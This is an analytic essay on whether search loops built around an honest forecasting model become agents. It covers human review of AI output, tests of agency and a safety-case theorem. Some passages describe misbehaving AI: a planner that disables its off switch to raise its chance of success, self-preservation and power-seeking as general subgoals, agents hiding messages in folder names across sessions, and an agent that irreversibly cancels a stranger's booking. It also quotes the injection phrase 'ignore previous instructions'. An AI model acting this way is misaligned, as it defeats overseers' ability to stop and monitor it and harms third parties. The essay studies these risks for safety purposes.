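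Carrying out a plan usually takes several people. Falsifying the log requires a clerk willing to enter the numbers, and the clerk can refuse, complain, or take long enough for somebody else to notice. A program with access to the log can change it in a second. The robotic laboratory that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used for their protein experiments shows that machines can do much of the physical work too.

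### Reviewing more than anyone can read

These safeguards work only if people do the jobs well. The best recent evidence on the job of choosing comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

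| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the percentages and the growth figure start from the same months, the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

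The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He, Agarwal and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects, serious incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The measures are particularly weak evidence about a search loop, where the main worry is a rare plan that the Predictor overrates. Reviewers might also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't show how much attention people paid. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its use, so other companies may see smaller changes.

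People can also pay too little attention to AI advice. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in AAAI-26, a large AI conference that added AI-written reviews to the human ones. Although 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, only 13.8% said they had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper because of the AI review. Nearly half thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught, so many may have had good reasons for keeping their opinions. But if the manager keeps her opinion regardless of the Predictor's answers, spending more computation on them will not improve her decisions.

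### When good advice doesn't produce results

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, without human guidance, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

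The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells (68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with the models also got further through almost every procedure, even if they did not finish.

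For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them ordered materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A person who chooses among a model's suggestions adds little safety if they can't tell which ones are good, and even a correct suggestion may require skill to carry out.

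The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After combining all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. A Predictor that returned 0.5 for a doubtful DNA sequence might have prompted the novices to check it, but the trial did not include such a system.

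This weakness limits both the good and the harm a novice can do with a Predictor. It also gives companies a reason to replace the novice with a machine.

### The economic argument against keeping people

Branwen argues that competition will push people out of the loop. He starts from the premise that users want results and not advice: they would like to be at their destination without driving there. He adds that as machines speed up, people become the slowest part of the process. By Amdahl's law, if people account for a share *h* of the time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

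1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore never become more than twice as fast without removing the overseer.

He also argues that people contribute less as the machines improve, and eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partners mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, in his account, human errors as trivial as a misplaced click increasingly decided games. People who rely on such programs also lose the skill to check them. He points to signs that pressure of work was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.

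He also argues that agency makes a system better at prediction itself, because an agent can choose which data to gather and how long to think. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games and then surpassed people by playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so in his view the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. He concedes that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. He also accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes the economic argument that laboratories build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

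The strength of this pressure depends on how much of each round the person takes up. If each of the pharmacologist's tests takes two weeks and she spends an hour choosing the next one, replacing her would save 0.3% of the time. But when a program tests a software change in ten seconds and a person then spends ten minutes reading the result, removing that person makes each round 61 times as fast. Branwen's argument is much stronger for planners that write code than for experiments on living cells.

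It is also stronger for some of the four jobs than for others. Chess has a fixed goal and a clear result, so a program can choose every move without anyone having to decide what winning means. In a factory, people may disagree about whether to aim for output, safety or next year's profits. A company can automate fast decisions and still have people set the goals and limits, as when a trading firm lets a program buy and sell within a budget.

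The argument about intelligence does not show that the Predictor has to become an agent. Some of Branwen's examples of useful "actions" are mechanisms inside a network, such as selecting which parts of the input to weight most heavily, which transformers already do and the Predictor would too. The experiments with 20 Questions showed that a scaffold can choose what data to gather for the model inside it. Branwen himself refers readers to a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. But the manager could still lose her job even if the Predictor remains a tool, because a short program around it could make her choices.

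### What the AI laboratories report

The leading AI laboratories have the tools, money and competitors that Branwen's argument assumes. Two of them, Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*, 2026) and OpenAI (*Research acceleration*, 2026), have published figures on how much of their own research they have handed over to AI. Both companies reported on themselves, and their own AI systems made some of the ratings. The figures also concern trained agents, such as Anthropic's Claude models, not scaffolds around a hedging predictor.

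| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals | People set research priorities |
| Proposing options | Agents designed every experiment in one AI safety project | High-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Choosing among them | A model's next step beat the researcher's in 64% of selected cases | People judge which ideas and results to pursue |
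| Carrying out the work | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Agents did 3.1 workdays for each human workday in mid-August |

The 64% figure comes from 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, so the human choices were worse than usual. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged which next step was better. In November 2025, the best model had won 51% of these comparisons. In the safety project, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

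OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure doesn't separate interventions that corrected a mistake from those that changed the request. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. Better work would raise that rate, but it could also rise if staff became less attentive and the model judging the sessions missed the same errors they did.

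The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now a bottleneck at Anthropic too, as Amdahl's law would predict. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

So far, the order fits the reply to Branwen, since machines are taking over much of the execution while people still set the goals. That may change. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says people would supervise it, but supervision could mean anything from directing the research to approving a summary.

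### Does approving each step give a person control?

Suppose a scaffold proposes and ranks plans, and the manager's only job is to approve each plan before the scaffold carries it out. The number of plans she approves, or even rejects, doesn't show whether she controls the search. Imagine she and her deputy each review the same 1,000 plans, 20 of which are bad.

| | Bad plans refused | Good plans refused |
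|---|---|---|
| Manager | 16 of 20 (80%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Deputy | 1 of 20 (5%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |

The manager and the deputy both refuse plans regularly. The manager steers the loop because she refuses bad plans far more often than good ones. The deputy refuses one plan in twenty, but his choices are no better than random, so he slows the loop down and gives the owners somebody to blame without steering it.

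A company could measure this by planting plans it knows to be bad among the real ones. The planted plans should have high scores, because those are the bad plans a search is likely to find. None of the studies above ran such a test, so their figures on approvals and interventions don't show how much control people had.

The manager's control also depends on what happens after she refuses a plan. If the scaffold keeps submitting plans until she approves one, it is searching for her mistakes as well as the Predictor's. If she wrongly approves 5% of bad plans, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she approves at least one of twenty bad plans is about 64%. She has more control if a refusal stops the loop until she has changed the goal or ruled out a whole class of plans.

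She also needs to see more than the winning plan and its score. If she ranks a few options before seeing the scaffold's ranking, the differences show where her own knowledge would change the decision. If the two rankings always agree, either her own judgment matches the scaffold's ranking or she has learned to guess it. The planted plans can help tell which.

A person who only approves plans at the pace the scaffold sets is mostly carrying out the scaffold's search, unless tests show that she catches bad plans and that her refusals change what the loop does next. A manager who sets the goal, writes ten options and lets code pick the best may have more control than one who approves a thousand plans she had no part in writing.

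Hedging makes it harder to approve plans without thinking. If the predictor answers 50% for all ten plans, a manager has no ranking to follow and must use her own knowledge or refuse them all. Once the search loop has turned those answers into 83% for one plan and 41% for another, she can follow the scores without understanding either plan.

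## Is a loop of honest answers an agent?

A manager who follows the scores without understanding the plans carries out whatever the loop selects. Researchers have proposed several tests for whether such a loop is an agent, even if the Predictor inside it has no goals. The tests give the same result for most single questions and for fully automatic planners, but different results for some of the loops in between.

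### LawZero's three pillars

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, so removing any one of them should remove much of the danger.

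LawZero wants Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. A scaffold can undo both restrictions, because its tools add affordances and its selection rule adds a preference.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a preference as a broken symmetry between outcomes. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its observations has no such preference, but one whose designers give double weight to one class does. Asking a thinking loop about both outcomes can reveal a preference. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge will carry a crane, and then whether it will fail to. A loop that averages over its intermediate statements might return probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A loop that tries forty sets of statements and keeps the highest probability might return 0.8 and 0.7. These add up to 1.5 instead of 1, which shows that the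 loop favours whichever outcome the user asks about.

The pillars don't come with a scale for measuring them. One candidate for measuring affordances is empowerment, which Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use to measure agency. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what it will observe next. It is 1 bit if two actions reliably lead to two different observations, 0.53 bits if each action leads to the other's observation 10% of the time, and zero if the actions make no difference.

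### Would the system choose differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will go left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

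A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process passes the test, but the learned behaviour usually fails because it no longer changes after training.

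The factory planner passes the test because its scaffold writes each result into the context. If night shifts begin to lower output, a few bad months on record will reduce the Predictor's estimates, and the planner will stop scheduling night shifts. If the scaffold recorded nothing and nobody updated the context, the planner would keep scheduling them and fail.

The test can also identify a system's goal. The experimenter cuts off a variable's later effects, then changes how that variable comes about. If the system still adapts, the variable is its goal. The mouse cares about its position only because position leads to cheese, so it would ignore changes in the ice if position no longer affected the cheese. A planner whose stated goal is for the production log to show a 5% increase would adapt to changes in how clerks fill in the log, even if nobody read it. It would ignore changes in real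 output if these no longer affected the log, so the test identifies the log as its goal, even if the manager intended something else.

A planner that only maximises a forecast can still have a reason to influence people. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that developers reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by shifting the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later showed that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If developers build it from records of past users, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. The Predictor also learns from records how people react, so a planner whose goal is a building permit will choose the arguments that work on inspectors, even if every forecast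 it uses is honest.

The test for agency takes into account how a system was created, which helps explain why LawZero insists on consequence-invariant training. If developers kept whichever version of the Predictor had the best effects after release, the Predictor and its training would together pass the test. LawZero's rules forbid that selection, but they apply only to training the Predictor. A company that runs ten scaffolds for a year and keeps the most profitable one is still selecting the whole system for its effects.

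### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of skill, and the other that it chooses at random. For one choice among *N* options,

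MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(*d*)] − ln(1/*N*), with π_β(*d*) = exp(β*U*_*d*) / Σ_*j* exp(β*U*_*j*).

*d* is the option the system picks, *U*_*d* is how much that option is expected to serve the goal, and β is how strictly the system pursues the goal. The maximum is taken over β, which gives the value that best predicts the behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always does, MEG is 0.69, or ln 2, the highest possible value with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

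The formula for π_β is the same as the rule for soft best-of-*n* selection. Lowering β to protect a planner from the Predictor's errors therefore also makes the planner less goal-directed by this measure. The measure falls to zero when the planner chooses at random.

If a loop always picks one of the *k* options tied for best out of *N*, the measure is ln(*N*/*k*). For 1,000 plans with a single best one, that is 6.9. If half of the plans are equally good and the rest are worse, it is only 0.69, because picking a good plan is then weak evidence of aiming at anything. MacDermott and colleagues saw this pattern in a small simulated grid, where an optimal agent's behaviour became less goal-directed as they widened the goal from one square to four. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea: they describe the behavioural sign of intention as reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour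 would almost never reach.

If the Predictor hedges completely, returning 0.5 for every plan, the scaffold has to choose at random and its MEG is zero. The planner is then neither goal-directed nor useful, but a loop that sharpens the Predictor's answers restores both properties.

The result depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. MEG is zero towards anything a system cannot affect, so a forecast of the weather in Montréal has zero MEG towards the weather. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way can have the maximum MEG towards its own outputs, so that result is uninformative. Errors in the Predictor can also make a planner's MEG higher towards a high score than towards real success. If a planner always picks the higher-scoring of two plans, but that plan is the better one only 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.69 towards a high score and 0.19 towards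 real success.

### Five systems compared

The table applies these definitions to five systems built around the same Predictor. The entries in the second column are rough judgments and leave out intelligence, which the Predictor supplies in every case.

| System | Affordances and goal-directedness | Causal test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single question about the weather | Can only report a number; no goal by design | Not an agent | 0 towards the weather |
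| A loop that splits that question and averages the answers | Can only report a number; no goal if it treats yes and no alike | Not an agent | 0 towards the weather |
| An experiment chooser whose tests a person runs | Few affordances, all dependent on the person; prefers informative tests | Agent | High towards what the laboratory learns; 0 towards which compound is active |
| An automatic planner with tools | Many affordances; prefers plans likely to reach its goal | Agent, if news of changes reaches its context | Up to 6.9 for each choice among 1,000 plans |
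| A planner that also keeps a memory and rewrites its scaffold | Affordances that can grow; a goal that can change | Agent | Up to 69 over ten such choices, if the researcher includes the right goal |

The Predictor's weights could be identical in all five rows, and only the code and people around it differ. A loop can therefore be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not. Kenton and colleagues likewise argue that advanced reinforcement learning systems can combine non-agentic components into an agentic whole.

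### Where the tests disagree

The tests give the most clearly different results for the experiment chooser. It is an agent by the causal test, because it would choose different pools if the assay worked differently, and having a person run the experiments doesn't change that. It is only slightly agentic by LawZero's pillars, because the person can refuse any experiment. The pillars are more informative about safety here, provided that the person actually refuses bad experiments.

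The causal test and MEG also disagree about a planner that records no results, but in the opposite direction. The planner fails the causal test for the same reason as the thermostat, but its MEG can be high because its choices still fit its goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that arise, and they suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from apparent ones. This distinction may not matter much to the people affected, because a planner that never learns from its results can still do serious harm with its first plan.

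Even a single question can be a difficult case if the answer affects the event. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run when the published forecast is zero, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to that chance. The only forecast that stays correct once published is 20%, since 10% + ½ × 20% = 20%. If each point added 0.8 points, it would be 50%. The published number changes with its effects on depositors, so on a simple reading of the causal test the system is an agent that aims at accurate forecasts.

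Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold find such a number. The Predictor only estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. If several forecasts are self-consistent, say 5% and 60%, the scaffold may choose the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. That is a preference about the world, and the designers accept it as long as the rule behind it is explicit. They also describe their guardrail as intentionally sensitive to consequences.

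It is hard to know which version of the self-rewriting planner the test results apply to. If the planner replaces its selection rule in March, a measurement from February applies to a different program.

### The older dispute about tools

Karnofsky made his case for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute's fears applied mainly to agents and that developers could build a powerful tool instead. The tool would show people the best action, its likely consequences, and the alternatives.

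Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later that year that the Google Maps comparison makes this look too easy. Drivers know what they want from a route and can judge the one they see. A plan to cure a disease could have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read. The tool would have to pick out the consequences people care about, which requires much of the same understanding of human values that a safe agent would need.

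The Predictor avoids part of this problem because it doesn't write the summary. The manager can ask it whether a plan will raise the figure in the log and whether the plan will raise real output, and get an honest estimate each time. But she has to think of the second question herself, and an automatic planner sends the Predictor only the questions written into its code.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed a different way to limit the danger. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Some of these services could plan and act, so his proposal does not depend on excluding agency. A factory planner with a budget of $10,000, a fixed list of tools and an end date of June 30 is an agent by the causal test, but it is also a bounded service. Bengio and colleagues listed similar limits in 2025,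 including narrow knowledge, fewer possible actions and short planning horizons.

On Drexler's approach, the difference between the last two rows of the table matters more than the label "agent". The ordinary planner stays within its limits as long as the surrounding software enforces them. The planner that rewrites its scaffold may be able to remove those limits, and with a long memory it can work for many months on a task it could not finish in one. A company could also combine many bounded services into a system whose overall task has no clear limit.

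### What critics said about Scientist AI

After Bengio and colleagues published their proposal in 2025, critics in online discussions objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One example was a program that classifies chess moves by quality. It counts as a classifier while people read its output, but it becomes a chess player when somebody plays its top-rated move, even though the program itself hasn't changed. The same is true of the factory planner when somebody carries out its top-rated plan.

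Some critics went further and argued that a system becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. A defender of the proposal answered that powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs that will bring about a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. Their outputs therefore depend on how people will respond. An honest oracle selects its answer by a standard such as truth, so its answer would stay the same if people responded differently, even though the outcome would change. The defender excluded forecasts that influence whether they come true, like the one about the bank.

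This answer works for the Predictor but not for the planner. If workers begin to resist a plan to speed up the production line, the Predictor honestly lowers its estimate of that plan's chance of success. The scaffold then picks another plan, perhaps one that the workers won't notice until it is too late to object. The planner adapts to their resistance because it always selects the plan with the highest predicted chance of success. The defender conceded much of this, accepting that a scaffold with feedback from the world could in principle produce dangerous agency, in the same way as reinforcement learning over long periods, but found a request for a single plan much less worrying.

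They also disagreed about how much the training method matters. The defender argued that training on outcomes in the world, such as a company's share price over several years, is much more likely to produce a dangerous agent than training on the quality of each answer. A critic agreed that this is probably true for a fixed amount of computation, but argued that if agency makes a system more capable, a non-agentic system would need more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation might bring some agency back. Neither side had evidence of how large either effect is. In a loop, developers can also get some of the extra ability, and the agency that comes with it, from the scaffold.

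### A goal that people can read

The designers' best reply is that agency in a scaffold is safer because people can see it. Bengio and colleagues formalized this in their 2026 paper by requiring any selection outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. Their examples include calibration on the fixed dataset, results on fixed tests and lower predicted harm, but not raising factory output. They leave the rules for more capable scaffolds to future work.

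An auditor can read a written goal before the loop starts. With a trained agent, she has to infer the goal from its behaviour or from the network's internal workings, and MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on inferring goals from internal workings was still at an early stage. A manager who dislikes the written goal can rewrite one line, whereas a company that retrains an agent cannot be sure what the new version has learned. The scaffold can also have a spending limit, a maximum number of rounds and a command that ends the program.

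Because a scaffold's written goal is not learned in training, it also avoids a failure that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 as goal misgeneralisation. In this failure, an AI system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour in use. The Predictor may still misinterpret the wording of a written goal in an unfamiliar situation.

A readable goal doesn't make a system less of an agent. Wilson and colleagues describe an agent as a system that acts rationally on its beliefs and desires, and whose actions an observer can trace back to their causes. A planner with an explicit goal fits this description better than one whose goal is hidden. Wilson and colleagues still see explicit preferences as useful for control. They argue that as agents get better at seeking information to resolve uncertainty, external restrictions become less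 effective and people have to adjust the agents' preferences instead.

The goal is also only one part of the loop. If a language model proposes the plans, it may have learned aims of its own and could leave out plans that conflict with them. The auditor can read the rule that picked the winning plan, but can't see why the other 999 were on the list.

### What a readable goal leaves open

A goal can be easy to read and still be wrong. If the scaffold's goal is "the factory reports no accidents in June", the plans most likely to succeed include closing the factory and punishing workers who report injuries, even though an auditor will probably see a sensible safety target. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared this problem, goal misspecification, to the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes. People who gain from a loophole work hard to find it, and a system with more computation can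 exploit smaller ambiguities. The auditor has to imagine every plan the wording allows, and the loop can compare thousands of them.

Search can also produce harmful subgoals that appear nowhere in the code. Suppose the planner's goal is to meet a sales target in December, and there is a 10% chance that the managers will switch it off before then. The target has a 90% chance of success if the planner keeps running and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A plan that leaves the off switch alone succeeds with probability

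0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

An otherwise identical plan that prevents the managers from using the switch succeeds with probability 0.90. If both plans are on the list and the Predictor estimates their chances of success correctly, the scaffold picks the one that disables the switch. In general, disabling the switch adds *h*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) to the chance of success, where *h* is the chance of a shutdown, *s*₁ is the chance of success if the planner keeps running, and *s*₀ is the chance if it stops. This is positive for any goal that the planner is more likely to achieve while running, so changing the goal from sales to safety would not remove the problem.

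Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that, on theoretical grounds, self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal results of goal-directed optimisation, because these subgoals help with almost any objective. Honest forecasts don't prevent this, and here better forecasts make it worse. If the Predictor hedged and gave both plans 0.5, the scaffold would have no basis for choosing between them, whereas an accurate Predictor gives disabling the switch a clear advantage.

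The danger is smaller if the list contains only ordinary plans, or if the task ends before anyone is likely to use the switch. Visibility also helps, because the manager can ask the Predictor whether the winning plan would make the loop harder to stop, and have the scaffold reject the plan if so. She would need a similar check for every other harmful subgoal she could think of.

MacDermott and colleagues proved a result that could help auditors find subgoals early. Suppose the planner's choices affect December sales only through the state of the company at the end of October. The planner's MEG towards that October state, taken over all the ways the planner might value the state, is then at least as high as its MEG towards December sales. An auditor could therefore look in October for signs that the planner is collecting money, access or control, without waiting to see how it uses them. The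 result applies only if the auditor's description of the October state includes everything through which the planner affects December sales.

A planner that can rewrite its scaffold could change the goal, the spending limit or the stop command, which weakens even the advantages of a readable goal. Its developers could keep these lines in files the planner has no permission to edit, but the rest of the code could still change faster than anyone can read it.

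## Which parts of the safety case hold for the whole system

Calling a planner an agent doesn't establish how likely it is to do harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on that likelihood for the Predictor alone, based on a few assumptions. Only some of those assumptions still hold when a loop runs around the Predictor.

### The theorem

The designers name a harmful event *H*, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that seems to raise the risk of *H* too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the answers that pass this guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit, *A*_safe, compared with withholding every answer. The definition uses the exact posterior to measure that rise, so "dangerous" means dangerous as far as the training data can show.

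The paper sorts all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

*P*(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability on the left equals

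Σ_*B* *P*(*B*) *P*(dangerous | *B*),

where *B* runs over the bands. Each *P*(dangerous | *B*) is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, and the *P*(*B*) add up to 1. Training can therefore move Predictors from high loss to low loss as much as it likes. It adds danger only if it favours the dangerous ones among Predictors with similar loss.

Suppose two Predictors in a billion are dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most two in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. The formal condition requires only that the multiplier, *C*_bad, is finite, so the product could exceed 1, which would make the bound useless. The safety case therefore depends on informal arguments that both factors are small.

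*R*_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this number only for scale, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single misconception produced all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%.

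*C*_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as gradient size.

The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about *C*_bad. With unlimited training, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior. The system is then safe if the exact posterior would stay within *A*_safe behind the guardrail. This result does not apply to a Predictor whose training stopped early.

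### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude agentic scaffolds, deliberate misuse, hostile queries and interactions among several Predictors from their safety case. They also exclude uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They don't claim that the posterior captures every hazard, since the dataset may contain too little information about some of them.

The safety case excludes uncoordinated mistakes. That is reasonable for a Predictor that answers separate questions, because one wrong forecast rarely causes a catastrophe. But it leaves a large gap for a planner, which tends to act on the mistakes that make a plan look good. The safety case also excludes interacting Predictors, which matters when two companies run competing planners, even if each planner is acceptable alone. Calling one Predictor a thousand times does not raise this problem.

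The theorem also covers only the harm that the designers named. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a user who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. It could not undo this when the user asked. The agent ran on Claude and had no Predictor as a guardrail. But a guardrail that checked only for an escape from human oversight would have allowed the cancellation, and under the theorem this would not be a failure.

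### What the authors allow around the Predictor

When the system needs to search or use tools, LawZero wants separate, auditable code to do it behind a guardrail. The paper requires explicit, audited criteria for deciding which answers to release, which of several self-consistent forecasts to publish, and which of several coherent outputs to use.

The paper's examples of acceptable criteria, such as a low training loss or a lower predicted risk of harm, all concern accuracy or safety. Reaching a user's goal isn't among them, but they are only examples. Bengio and colleagues also describe the requirement as sufficient for their present analysis, not as necessary for every scaffold. They therefore neither approve nor explicitly reject a planner that selects for higher sales.

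Besides limiting tools to reducing the Predictor's error on the current query, the authors require any document a tool brings in to be rewritten in the same way as the training data. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor should receive a record that somebody wrote those words. The authors expect this to give partial protection against hidden commands. A user's scaffold that pastes search results straight into the context lacks that protection, even if its selection rule has passed an audit.

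### Memory comes back through the scaffold

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, as a precaution against long-running schemes. A loop gives it memory by writing earlier results into the context.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an agent as a fixed language model that a program, the harness, connects to a computer. It notes that if such an agent makes no random choices, it can always recompute its earlier internal messages, because its context only grows. The same applies to a Predictor that receives the full record of a run, within the limits of what one call can compute. It wouldn't have to store a plan between calls if it could work out the same plan again each time.

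Losing statelessness alone does limited damage to the safety case, because an honest Predictor with a longer context just has more evidence. Memory would help a Predictor that already had harmful aims, but the theorem is supposed to make such aims rare. The theorem's bound still holds without statelessness, but the system loses a backup in case the bound fails.

A scaffold can keep the memory small by storing only the Predictor's answers, as whole percentages. Each answer then carries at most 6.7 bits, so a thousand fit in less than a kilobyte. Notes that a language model writes for itself can carry far more information. Some memory is useful for safety, and the paper allows the scaffold to give the guardrail a history of earlier queries. Without that history, the guardrail could not detect a series of answers that are harmless separately but harmful together.

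Developers may not know where a system keeps its memory. Lu and Bengio describe tests in which OpenAI intended agents in separate sessions to work independently, but the agents left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents began writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The case shows that restarting a program does not clear its memory if the program can write to anything that survives the restart. Because these were trained agents, the case is not evidence of what a Predictor would do.

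### When the loop's results reach training

Running a loop does not change the Predictor's weights, so it does not by itself break consequence-invariance. The danger comes from how a company later uses the results.

| What the company does with the results | Does training stay consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|
| Puts them in the context of the next query | Yes, because no training takes place |
| Adds all of them, as ordinary records, to the dataset for a new training run | Yes |
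| Rewards the Predictor for answers that led to successful plans | No |
| Trains several versions and keeps the one whose planner earned the most | No |

A company can break the rule without noticing. Suppose its engineers retrain the Predictor with new settings whenever customers complain about the planner, and stop when the complaints stop. The training code contains no reward for pleasing customers, but the engineers have selected a Predictor for its effects.

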